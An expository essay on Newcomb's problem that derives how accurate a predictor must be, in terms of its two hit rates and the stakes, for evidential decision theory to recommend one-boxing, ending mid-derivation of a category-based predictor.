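# Newcomb's problem and predictor accuracy: when evidential decision theory's advice holds

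## Newcomb's problem and the two ways of deciding it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. The agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and it keeps whatever is inside.

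The difficulty is that the contents of the opaque box depend on an earlier prediction. A predictor studied the agent and forecast its choice, then put the million in the box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right, but it does not know the forecast. By the time the agent chooses, the contents cannot change.

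| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Authors use different sums, so M will stand for the sum that may be in the opaque box and K for the sum in the transparent one.

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it in 1963 from a mutual friend at Princeton, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Martin Gardner brought it to a wider audience in his *Scientific American* column of July 1973. He passed more than 650 pages of readers' letters to Nozick and gave him most of the March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letters,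 89 favoured taking one box, 37 favoured taking both, and the remaining 22 proposed some form of cheating or held that the conditions were impossible or contradictory.

### Credence and conditional probability

Both standard answers rest on credences. A credence is an agent's degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A conditional probability is the agent's credence in one thing, supposing that another is true.

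Suppose a woman watches her neighbour leave for work on 100 mornings. It rains on 30 of them, and on 27 of those he carries an umbrella. On the 70 dry mornings he carries it 3 times. With nothing else to go on, her credence that tomorrow will be wet is 0.3. Tomorrow comes, and she sees him walk past with the umbrella. He carried it on 30 mornings in all, and 27 of those were wet, so her credence in rain should now be 27/30, or 0.9. The general rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* takes from standard probability theory, is

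P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A),

where P(S | A) means "the probability of S given A" and P(A) is not zero. Here S is rain and A is the umbrella, and the sum is 0.27 divided by 0.30.

The neighbour carries his umbrella because he has read the weather forecast, and the conditions behind the forecast also cause the rain. If the woman hid his umbrella, it would still rain. One event can therefore be excellent evidence for another without influencing it, and in Newcomb's problem the agent's own choice is evidence of this kind.

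### The evidential calculation

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the highest expected value, given that it performs the act. An expected value is an average of the possible payoffs, with each payoff weighted by its probability. In symbols, the evidential value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S),

where S runs over the possible states of the world, u(A, S) is what the agent gets from doing A in state S, and Σ is an instruction to add up the results. The theory goes back to Richard Jeffrey's 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. Most philosophers knew decision theory in Jeffrey's form when Nozick's paper came out, as the *Preface to this edition* (2016) in a reissued book by Ellery Eells recalls, which is part of why the paper caused such a stir.

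Take a predictor with an accuracy, R, of 0.9. This means that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 90% of the people who go on to one-box, and two-boxing for 90% of the people who go on to two-box. Suppose too that the agent's own conditional credences match those figures. Then:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, work through the same case and get the same totals. So does the statistician Radford Neal (2026) in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, and he also puts the accuracy at which the advice switches at only 0.5005. At an accuracy of 0.9, the evidential case for taking one box is overwhelming.

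### The causal calculation

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose expected effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Its formula differs from the evidential one in a single term:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S).

The states S are now those the agent cannot influence, and the agent weights them by its credence P(S), without supposing that it will choose any particular act. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) compare the two theories this way in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. Their formula also has a term for things the act influences, but in Newcomb's problem no such things remain once the act and the forecast are fixed.

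Let q be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Then:

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out ahead by $1,000 whatever the value of q, and the comparison doesn't use the figure of 0.9. An agent should therefore take both boxes whether it is almost sure that the opaque box is full or almost sure that it is empty.

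Philosophers have formulated CDT in several ways. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional, such as the probability that if the agent were to take one box, the forecast would have been one-boxing. Because the choice has no effect on the forecast, this equals the unconditional probability that the forecast was one-boxing. The corresponding probability for taking two boxes is the same. Lewis later used hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on the agent's acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such versions agree about Newcomb's problem, so the formula above can represent them all here.

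### Why dominance does not settle it

This result holds for every value of q, which suggests a shorter argument that doesn't use probabilities. One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state and the choice cannot affect which state holds. If the opaque box is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. The choice cannot change whether the box is full or empty, so two-boxing dominates. Nozick imagined that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that somebody stares into it for a week before the agent chooses. He thought this did not change the decision. Whatever the onlooker sees, he knows that the agent would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

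But dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as independent of what he does, when studying makes passing more likely. A dominance argument therefore needs states that are independent of the acts, and the two theories disagree about the kind of independence required.

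On the causal view, dominance reasoning applies only if the act doesn't affect which state comes about. It therefore applies to the boxes, since choosing between them doesn't affect whether the box is full, but not to the exam, since the student's choice can affect whether they pass.

On the evidential view, the states must have the same probability whichever act the agent performs. The states "the box is full" and "the box is empty" fail this requirement, because at 90% accuracy the chance that the box is full is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. A defender of EDT can instead divide the possibilities into "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", which have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under either act. Under this division, one-boxing pays more if the predictor is right, and two-boxing pays more if the predictor is wrong.

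| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row beats the other in both columns. Weighting the columns by 0.9 and 0.1 gives totals of $900,000 and $101,000 again. A causal theorist will reject these columns because, once the forecast has been made, the agent's act determines whether it was right. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the whole disagreement as one about which states may go into the formula for expected utility, since both camps can use the same formula.

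Many of Gardner's correspondents raised the evidential objection to dominance. Nozick had stated it in his original paper but rejected it because of cases like this one, which Gardner printed in the column. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency to behave like a scholar. T had neither the gene nor the tendency. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and mildly prefers the academic life. He reasons that becoming an academic would be a sign that S is his father, and so that he will die young, whereas becoming a ballplayer would be a sign that T is. He chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The probability of the disease varies with the act, but nothing the man does now can change who his father is. Nozick took this to show that what matters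 is whether acts influence states, not just whether they affect our estimate of them.

The example is less damaging to EDT than it looks. The man already knows that he likes the idea of a scholarly life, and that taste may be evidence about the gene before he chooses. If so, choosing baseball gives him no further evidence that he lacks it. Nozick also wrote that anyone who offers a clear case as a guide to an unclear one must explain why the second is less clear, and that the explanation must not be one that would justify a different choice. He required the same of the one-boxers who had written in with their own analogies.

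The dominance argument is valid given causal independence, but an evidential theorist denies that causal independence is the right test. One-boxers point out that people who take one box generally leave richer, and causal theorists answer that the problem happens to reward irrationality. Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT recommends managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him about EDT because of a different example, but they do not think that Newcomb's problem proves it. They observe that an agent asking how well it would do by taking one box cares about the worlds where it takes one box, and that the probability that the money is there in those worlds is the conditional probability EDT uses. They also note that other theories recommend taking one box without valuing acts for the news they bring.

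### What the problem assumes

The two calculations conflict only if a number of background conditions hold. Neal lists thirteen, most of which he takes to be uncontroversial although authors often leave them unstated. Apart from one condition about what the agent knows of itself, they come to this:

- The predictor makes the forecast and fills the boxes before the agent sits down to deliberate, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. The agent then has ample time to think. Neal regards this order as crucial, because thinking done before the forecast might influence it. Some of Gardner's readers saw the same thing, and said that they would try to become one-boxers if the predictor had yet to make up its mind.
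- There is no backward causation. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look directly into the future. If choosing one box could reach back and fill it, CDT would favour one-boxing as well.
- The examination leaves the agent's way of thinking essentially as it was, and the agent is free, in the ordinary sense of the word, to reconsider and come to a new conclusion.
- The predictor is equally accurate about those who take one box and those who take two. Neal adopts this mainly for simplicity and allows that the two figures could differ somewhat.
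- The agent knows the rules and the accuracy R, on evidence strong enough that it ignores the possibility of being mistaken about them.
- Only the money from this one episode matters. The agent is not building a reputation for later rounds, and does not care what other participants receive or what the predictor can afford.
- Each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last. Where that is false, one can adjust M and K until the payoffs stand in the right proportions.
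- The participants are human beings, some of whom one-box and some of whom two-box, and they include people inclined to think hard about it. They cannot all be perfectly rational, since perfectly rational people would all choose alike and the predictor would have nothing to do.

The last condition is that the participant receives the money in the chosen boxes once they are open. For practical use, Neal also counts scenarios where the predictor's accuracy is within some small margin of R.

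The assumption about the value of money matters less than it might seem to. One of Gardner's correspondents, the political scientist William Riker, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers differ only in how they value money. Nozick replied that two people could make identical choices among ordinary gambles and still choose differently in Newcomb's problem. Changing how money is valued also cannot change causal decision theory's advice, as long as more money is better than less.

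Newcomb himself raised a difficulty for anyone tempted to allow backward causation. Suppose the predictor leaves a slip of paper in the opaque box with a whole number on it, and the agent wins the million only if that number is prime. The predictor writes a prime if and only if the forecast is one-boxing. Backward causation would then seem to let the agent's choice make a number prime, which surely no choice can do. Nozick answered that a believer in backward causation need not claim that it can. The choice would affect which number the predictor wrote, and whether that number was prime would still be a matter of arithmetic.

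Philosophers disagree even when they grant every assumption on the list. Neal accepts them all and argues that in realistic cases the rational choice is to take both boxes. Without choosing between the theories, we can still ask what must be true of the predictor for EDT's advice to one-box to follow. A letter from the economist William Bamberger to Gardner comes close to this narrower question. Bamberger complained that the one-boxer works out the average payoff of people who take one box and the average payoff of people who take two, which are not the alternative payoffs open to a given individual. An evidential theorist has to take that seriously, because the $900,000 in the calculation above is this agent's expected value only if 0.9 is the right conditional probability for this agent, and even an impressive record of predictions may not establish such a probability.

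## The accuracy at which evidential decision theory says to take one box

Suppose for now that the agent has the right conditional probabilities for its own case. We can then work out how accurate the predictor must be for EDT to recommend taking one box.

### Deriving the condition

The earlier calculation used 0.9 for both of the predictor's hit rates. Let a be the share of one-boxers whom the predictor expected to one-box, and let b be the share of two-boxers whom it expected to two-box. EDT treats these rates as the agent's own credences. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines an evidential agent as one that maximizes expected utility under its subjective model of the world, which may or may not match the facts about the population.

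An agent who takes one box finds M with probability a and otherwise gets nothing:

V(one box) = a × M + (1 − a) × 0 = aM

An agent who takes both boxes gets K for certain. It also gets M if the predictor wrongly expected it to one-box, which has probability 1 − b:

V(both boxes) = K + (1 − b)M

EDT recommends one box when the first value is greater than the second:

aM > K + (1 − b)M

Subtracting (1 − b)M from both sides and dividing by M gives

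a + b − 1 > K/M.

The left-hand side is Youden's index, J, which medical statisticians use to score diagnostic tests. It equals a, the chance that the box is full given one-boxing, minus (1 − b), the chance that it is full given two-boxing. The right-hand side is the stake ratio, the sure sum divided by the predicted sum. With the standard sums the stake ratio is 0.001, so EDT recommends taking one box if a one-boxer's chance of finding the box full is more than 0.1 percentage points higher than a two-boxer's.

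EDT's advice depends only on the sum of the two hit rates, so a predictor can be very poor on one side and still be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. If a predictor fills the box for every one-boxer and for 998 of every 1,000 two-boxers, J is 1 + 0.002 − 1, or 0.002. The expected payoff is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $999,000 for two-boxing, so EDT still recommends one-boxing. If a predictor instead fills the box for only 2 of every 1,000 one-boxers and for no two-boxers, J is again 0.002 and the advice is the same, although the expected payoffs fall to $2,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

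If a predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers, J is zero. The opaque box is full 90% of the time whatever the agent does, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. A high hit rate for one-boxers therefore means little without the hit rate for two-boxers. Overall accuracy can't replace the two hit rates, because it also depends on how many people one-box.

### Equal hit rates

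If the predictor is equally good with both groups, a and b have a common value R, and J is 2R − 1. The condition becomes

R > 1/2 + K/(2M).

For the standard amounts, this gives the 0.5005 mentioned earlier. Many of the one-boxers who wrote to Gardner had calculated the same number and said they would take only the opaque box if the predictor was at least that likely to be right. At exactly 0.5005, both acts have an expected value of $500,500. Above it, one-boxing is worth JM − K more, which is $19,000 at an accuracy of 0.51 and $799,000 at 0.9.

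Suppose a predictor knows for certain what a person will do in a share s of cases and tosses a fair coin in the rest. The predictor's accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/2, and J equals s. EDT therefore recommends taking one box even if the predictor knows the answer only slightly more often than once in a thousand cases.

The threshold depends entirely on the stakes:

| M/K | Example: opaque box, transparent box | Stake ratio K/M | Threshold accuracy |
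|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,000, $1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| 100 | $100,000, $1,000 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| 10 | $10,000, $1,000 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | $3,000, $1,000 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | $1,000, $1,000 | 1 | none |

The last row marks a limit. J cannot exceed 1, so when K is at least as large as M, no predictor is accurate enough to make one-boxing better. The most that one-boxing could bring is M, which is then no more than the K the agent gives up. The two acts tie if K equals M and the predictor is perfect, and two-boxing is better in every other such case.

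Neal notes that some authors cut the ratio between the two sums to 100 or 10, perhaps because it is more plausible that each dollar is worth as much as the last when the range is smaller. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) test artificial learning agents on the problem with sums of $10 and $1. With these sums, one-boxing is the better policy when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55.

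### When extra money is worth less

Nozick pointed out in Gardner's column that readers who arrived at a cutoff of 0.5005 had either set out to maximize money or assumed that its value rises in proportion to the amount. The cutoff changes without that assumption, which doesn't fit most people, since they would value a first $1,000 more than another $1,000 on top of a million.

Let u(x) be the value to the agent of winning x dollars. With equal hit rates, EDT recommends one box when

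R × u(M) + (1 − R) × u(0) > R × u(K) + (1 − R) × u(M + K).

Rearranging gives

R × [u(M) − u(K)] > (1 − R) × [u(M + K) − u(0)].

The bracket on the left is how much better off a one-boxer is than a two-boxer if the predictor is right. The bracket on the right is how much better off a two-boxer is if the predictor is wrong. Solving for R gives the threshold:

R > [u(M + K) − u(0)] / ([u(M + K) − u(0)] + [u(M) − u(K)]).

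If u(x) = x, this reduces to the earlier formula. For any agent that prefers more money to less, the threshold lies between 1/2 and 1 as long as M is larger than K. Diminishing value can therefore raise the required accuracy a lot, but evidential decision theory still recommends one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough.

A common assumption is that the value of money is proportional to the logarithm of total wealth, so that doubling one's wealth is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. If the predictor is wrong, an agent who starts with $10,000 ends up with $1,011,000 by two-boxing or $10,000 by one-boxing, a difference of 4.616 in natural logarithms. If the predictor is right, the agent ends up with $1,010,000 by one-boxing or $11,000 by two-boxing, a difference of 4.520. The threshold accuracy is therefore 4.616/(4.616 + 4.520), or about 0.505.

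That is ten times as far above one half as the original 0.5005, but it is still very low. With $1,000 of prior wealth the threshold is about 0.526, and with $100 it is about 0.575. The effect is large only for someone who urgently needs the smaller sum. Suppose an agent must pay a $1,000 ransom tonight and cares little about anything else. Its utilities might be 0 for u(0), 0.99 for u(K), and 1 for both of the larger sums. Its threshold is then 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so EDT tells it to take both boxes against a predictor who is right 95% of the time, without relying on the dominance argument.

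### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two accomplices separately and invite each to testify against the other. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both testify, both get medium sentences, and if neither does, both get short ones. Whatever the other does, each is better off testifying, yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both testified.

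Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoners' dilemma is the same decision as Newcomb's. He first changed the payoffs so that each player may take or leave a transparent box holding $1,000, and receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other player leaves their $1,000. A player who takes the $1,000 gets $1,001,000 or $1,000, and a player who leaves it gets $1,000,000 or nothing. These are Newcomb's figures, and in both problems the player has no influence over whether they get the million.

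The remaining difference is that the million depends on another person's choice and not on a prediction. Lewis removed this difference in stages. The prediction could be made before, during or after the agent's choice, as long as the agent has no effect on it. Nobody even has to form a belief about the agent, as long as the money depends on the outcome of some process that could support a prediction. One such process is to build a replica of the agent, put it in the same predicament and see what it does. Even a poor replica may have some predictive power. The easiest replica to find is another person who faces the same choice, such as the other prisoner.

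The argument works only if the other prisoner is a good enough replica, but the threshold is so low that the replica need not be very good. Lewis averaged the credence that the process predicts correctly given that the agent takes the $1,000 and the credence that it does so given that the agent leaves it. He said that EDT and CDT disagree when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. This is equivalent to J > K/M, since the average of a and b exceeds (1 + K/M)/2 exactly when a + b − 1 exceeds K/M. If value is proportional to money, the average has to exceed 0.5005.

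Lewis allowed that, on every theory, you should take the $1,000 if the other player is too different from you, if both players are apt to choose at random, or if r is high. He would have taken it however alike the players were. Some philosophers had dismissed Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to teach us anything, and he replied in part that Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in real life.

Not everyone accepts that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are identical. Schmidtz and Wright lay them out with the same M and K but decline to claim that they are equivalent. Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma is closer to his simplified, "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem, and he would defect in the dilemma. The algebra for the threshold is the same either way, and evidential decision theory's advice depends on how strongly a player's own choice bears on its credence about the other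 player's choice.

That can take much more than a hint of similarity when the payoffs are less lopsided than Lewis's. A standard textbook version gives each player these points, where cooperating corresponds to staying silent and defecting to testifying:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Let p be the player's credence that the two choices will match, and suppose that p is the same whichever choice the player makes. Then:

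V(cooperate) = 3p

V(defect) = 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

EDT recommends cooperating when 3p > 5 − 4p, so p must exceed 5/7, or about 0.714. The general formula for utilities gives the same threshold, 5/(5 + 2), where 5 is the gap between the players' possible payoffs if their choices differ and 2 is the gap if they match. If we imagine that the other player either thinks exactly as this one does or tosses a coin, the chance that they think alike must be above 3/7. In Lewis's version, it only had to be above 1/1,000.

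Believing that most people cooperate does not support cooperating in the way that believing the other player is similar can. Suppose a player is 80% confident that the other will cooperate, and its own choice does not change that confidence. Cooperating then yields an expected 2.4 points, and defecting yields 4.2.

With the textbook payoffs, Lewis's averaging can fail when the credences differ between the two acts. Let c be the credence that the other player cooperates given that this one does, and d the credence that the other defects given that this one does. EDT recommends cooperating when 3c + 4d > 5. If c is 0.5 and d is 1, the sum is 5.5, so EDT recommends cooperating. If c is 1 and d is 0.5, the sum is exactly 5 and the acts tie, although the average credence is 0.75 in both cases. Averaging works for Lewis's sums because taking the transparent box always adds $1,000. Here defecting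 adds 2 points if the other player cooperates and 1 point if the other defects, so EDT's advice depends on each credence, not just their average.

### Whether the threshold is too low

Nozick thought that people would disagree about the problem only if the predictor was "almost certain to be correct". In the 1969 paper he presumed that if the probability of a correct prediction were only 0.6, everyone would take both boxes. At that probability, EDT's expected value is $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both. If people would be right to take both, then EDT recommends the wrong choice even though its expected value for that choice is $199,000 higher.

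Neal thinks Nozick misjudged how people would behave. He expects many would take one box if the predictor were 60% accurate, and he points out that philosophers routinely discuss the problem with accuracies well below 100%. Several use 90%. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price use 95% when they argue that one-boxing has the better average return, but Neal observes that their argument would work just as well at 51%, where one-boxers would average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000. According to one account that Neal cites, Newcomb himself did not require a perfect predictor.

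Nozick and Neal were both guessing about how people would behave. Experiments can settle that question, but not whether people would choose well. On the second question, a causal theorist will repeat Bamberger's complaint about relying on averages. Sjölander complains that writers on both sides say one theory performs better without defining what it means for a theory to perform well.

I think the low threshold is by itself a weak objection to EDT. The threshold is low because $1,000 is so small compared with $1 million. Almost anyone would pay $1,000 for an action that really raised their chance of winning $1 million by one in 500, since the increase is worth $2,000 on average. EDT treats a difference in conditional probability the same way. Causal theorists object to this, but their objection is just as strong when the predictor is right 99% of the time.

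Someone who would take both boxes at 0.6 but one box at 0.99 isn't following CDT either, since CDT recommends two boxes at both. They could be following EDT with unusual values. Under the simple formula, the threshold reaches 0.6 only if the $1,000 is worth a fifth as much to them as the million. Under logarithmic utility, it reaches 0.6 only if they have about $33 in total. More likely, they give some weight to each theory or care about how the predictor works. The writer in Slate agreed that the paradox doesn't need a very accurate predictor, but would still take both boxes if the predictor relied only on statistics.

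The person might also doubt that the advertised accuracy applies to them, and this doubt is more reasonable when the accuracy is modest. A predictor could achieve 0.51 by reading 2 people in every 100 perfectly and tossing a coin for the other 98. An agent that knew it was one of the 98 would have a J of zero, and EDT would tell it to take both boxes even though 0.51 is well above the threshold. At an accuracy of 0.9999, coin tosses could account for at most 2 people in 10,000. Neal similarly says that it is harder to believe oneself an exception to a predictor who is almost never wrong.

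## Track records, error rates and base rates

An agent who hears that a predictor is right 90% of the time does not yet know whether EDT recommends one-boxing, because the figure could measure several things. It could be overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that turn out correct. It could refer to the hit rates a and b, which are calculated separately for people who took one box and people who took both. Or it could be the share of people forecast to take one box who did so, which medical statisticians would call the predictive value of a one-box forecast. A two-box forecast has its own predictive value.

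A patient who tests positive knows the result and wants the probability that she has the disease, which is the test's predictive value. An agent in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, doesn't know the forecast and wants the probability of a full box given each choice. EDT's condition, that J exceed K/M, therefore uses the hit rates.

Nozick's original description gives a track record but none of these figures. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks the reader to imagine a being that has often predicted the reader's choices correctly, has never been wrong about them as far as the reader knows, and has often been right about other people who faced the boxes. If everyone who faced the boxes took both, a predictor that always predicted two-boxing, without examining anyone, would have an equally good record with them, and that record would contain no information about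 what one-boxers find.

### A predictor that always says "two"

Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 people take both boxes. A predictor that always predicts two-boxing is 90% accurate overall, but it is right about none of the one-boxers (a = 0) and all of the two-boxers (b = 1), so J is zero. The opaque box is always empty, so EDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the stakes.

Stalnaker, in his *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), wrote that his intuitive reaction to Newcomb's problem was to take both boxes. He added that an agent who has taken both should bet against getting the million, but that after taking only one it would have been rational to bet on getting it. This pair of bets makes sense only if the prediction tends to vary with the choice. If the predictor always predicts two-boxing, the agent should bet against getting the million after either choice.

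A different predictor, facing the same 1,000 people, recognizes all 100 one-boxers but mistakes 100 of the 900 two-boxers for one-boxers. Its overall accuracy is also 90%, but its J is 0.889. One-boxers are certain to get the million, while two-boxers have a one in nine chance of getting it. At the standard stakes, EDT gives opposite advice for the two predictors despite their equal accuracy.

Overall accuracy is an average of the two hit rates, weighted by how many people choose each act:

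overall accuracy = t × a + (1 − t) × b,

where t is the base rate, the share of people who one-box. If half of them do, J is twice the overall accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 90% gives a J of 0.8. With any other base rate, the same overall accuracy is compatible with a range of values for J. The lowest values come from predictors whose mistakes are all about people who make the rarer choice. If m is the share who make the commoner choice, then

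J ≥ (overall accuracy − m) / (1 − m).

When 90% of people two-box, an overall accuracy of 95% guarantees a J of at least 0.5. At that base rate and the standard stakes, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever overall accuracy is above 90.01%. An agent who doesn't know the base rate can't use this threshold, and no overall accuracy short of 100% would guarantee that J is high enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing.

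Base rates differ greatly between groups. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a forum post, reproduces a survey in which 19 of 31 specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes and 8 favoured one. A predictor that always predicted two boxes would be correct for 70% of the specialists who took a side, but for only 29% of the Gardner correspondents who did. Its J would be zero for both groups.

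### Forecasts that usually prove right

High predictive values can mislead as well. Suppose that a predictor is right 90% of the time when it forecasts one-boxing and 90% of the time when it forecasts two-boxing, but that it forecasts one-boxing for only 10 people in every 1,000:

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Took both boxes | 1 | 891 | 892 |
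| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The predictor correctly predicted only 9 of the 108 one-boxers, so a is about 0.083. It correctly predicted 891 of the 892 two-boxers, so b is about 0.999, and J is about 0.082. If the opaque box can hold $10,000 and the other box holds $1,000, the stake ratio is 0.1, which is higher than J, so EDT recommends taking both. One-boxers average $833 and two-boxers $1,011. If the opaque box can hold $1,000,000 instead, EDT recommends one-boxing, since one-boxers average about $83,000 and two-boxers about $2,100.

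Conversely, a predictor can have good hit rates but poor predictive values. Suppose it correctly predicts 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, but only 10 people in 1,000 one-box. It fills the box for 9 of the 10 one-boxers and, by mistake, for 99 of the 990 two-boxers, so its forecasts of one-boxing are right only 9 times in 108. Two-boxers collect 99 of the 108 millions, and someone looking only at the winners might conclude that two-boxing is the better way to get the million. But a one-boxer has a 90% chance of the million and a two-boxer has a 10% chance, so J is 0.8 and EDT recommends one-boxing at these stakes.

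The predictive values do determine J if the agent also knows how common each choice and each forecast is. Let g and h be the predictive values of one-box and two-box forecasts, and let f be the share of forecasts that are for one-boxing. Then

J = (g + h − 1) × f(1 − f) / [t(1 − t)].

In the table, g + h − 1 is 0.8, f is 0.01 and t is 0.108, which gives 0.082 again. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing as often as people one-box, f equals t and the predictive values equal the hit rates.

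In a 1992 experiment that Neal describes, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave participants the right kind of information by telling them that 92% of the people who took one box had found the larger prize in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. The difference between these rates gives a J of 0.75. Because the prizes were 250 and 20 points, J needed to exceed only 0.08 for evidential decision theory to recommend taking one box. The prediction program was fictitious, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule, applied to participants' earlier answers, would have correctly predicted the choices of about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal suspects that these figures overstate the rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule and tested it on the same 40 people.

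### Is the problem underspecified?

In *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975), the philosopher Isaac Levi used the gap between overall accuracy and hit rates to argue that Newcomb's problem has no determinate answer. As Neal explains the argument, Levi takes "highly accurate" to mean that a prediction, whatever it is, has a probability close to 1 of being correct. This doesn't guarantee that both hit rates are high if far more people choose one act than the other. EDT needs both rates to give advice, and the usual description of the problem doesn't supply them.

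Neal replies that it is natural to include the hit rates themselves in the problem's description, since they reflect the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each act. This is a good answer for a thought experiment, where an author can stipulate the figures. But Levi's objection still applies to an agent who has been told only how often the predictor was right. That agent can resolve the problem by asking for the record broken down by choice.

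In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) also argue that the problem is underspecified, but because its description mixes up two games. In one game, the predictor fixes the hit rates and the agent chooses its probability of one-boxing. If the predictor is accurate enough, the agent should set that probability to 1. In the other game, the predictor fixes the chance that the box is full, and the agent's choice is statistically independent of the forecast, so the agent should take both boxes.

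They then prove that the agent can't play both games at once. Suppose that both hit rates equal R, which is above 1/2, and that the agent two-boxes with a probability z that is neither 0 nor 1. When the forecast is two-boxing, the odds that the agent takes both boxes rather than one are Rz to (1 − R)(1 − z). When the forecast is one-boxing, they are (1 − R)z to R(1 − z). If the choice is independent of the forecast, these odds must be equal, so R² = (1 − R)². Then R must be 1/2, which contradicts the assumption that it is above 1/2.

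The proof works for any R above 1/2, so Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant and that perfect prediction is "a red herring". They are right that accuracy doesn't affect whether the two games are compatible. When both choices are possible, independence means J is zero, but a predictor with any skill has a J above zero. A predictor therefore can't satisfy both conditions, whether its accuracy is 0.51 or 0.99.

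Accuracy still matters, however, to what the agent should do in the first game. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), a longer version of the paper, gives the agent's expected payoff in that game and says that the agent should take one box if the prediction algorithm is accurate enough. What counts as accurate enough depends on the hit rates and the stakes, exactly as in EDT's condition. The longer version also calls the agent's utilities irrelevant. They are irrelevant to the incompatibility proof, but the accuracy threshold depends on them.

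Neal rejects the claim that the description leaves open which game the agent is playing. In the second game, the prediction is statistically independent of the choice, so it involves no skill, and predictive skill is the defining feature of Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer also doesn't have to believe in that statistical independence, because the argument for causal decision theory requires only causal independence.

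Wolpert and Benford also point out that their analysis contains no time variable, so it would be unchanged if the "predictor" simply looked at the agent's choice after it was made. A table of choices and forecasts can therefore give the hit rates without showing whether the predictor foresaw the choices or observed them. EDT gives the same advice either way, as long as the agent's conditional credences are the same.

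### A predictor that sorts people into categories

Neal wanted to show that a predictor could meet EDT's condition without science fiction. His predictor sorts people into categories and uses data on how often people in each category one-box. A category might consist of people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Four such yes-or-no traits give 16 categories. The traits need not influence the choice. Height, for example, might be useful only because it is related to sex, which might be related to how people choose.

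For each category i, let wᵢ be its share of the population, qᵢ the proportion of its members who one-box, and pᵢ the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member. The hit rates are

a = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

b = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ.

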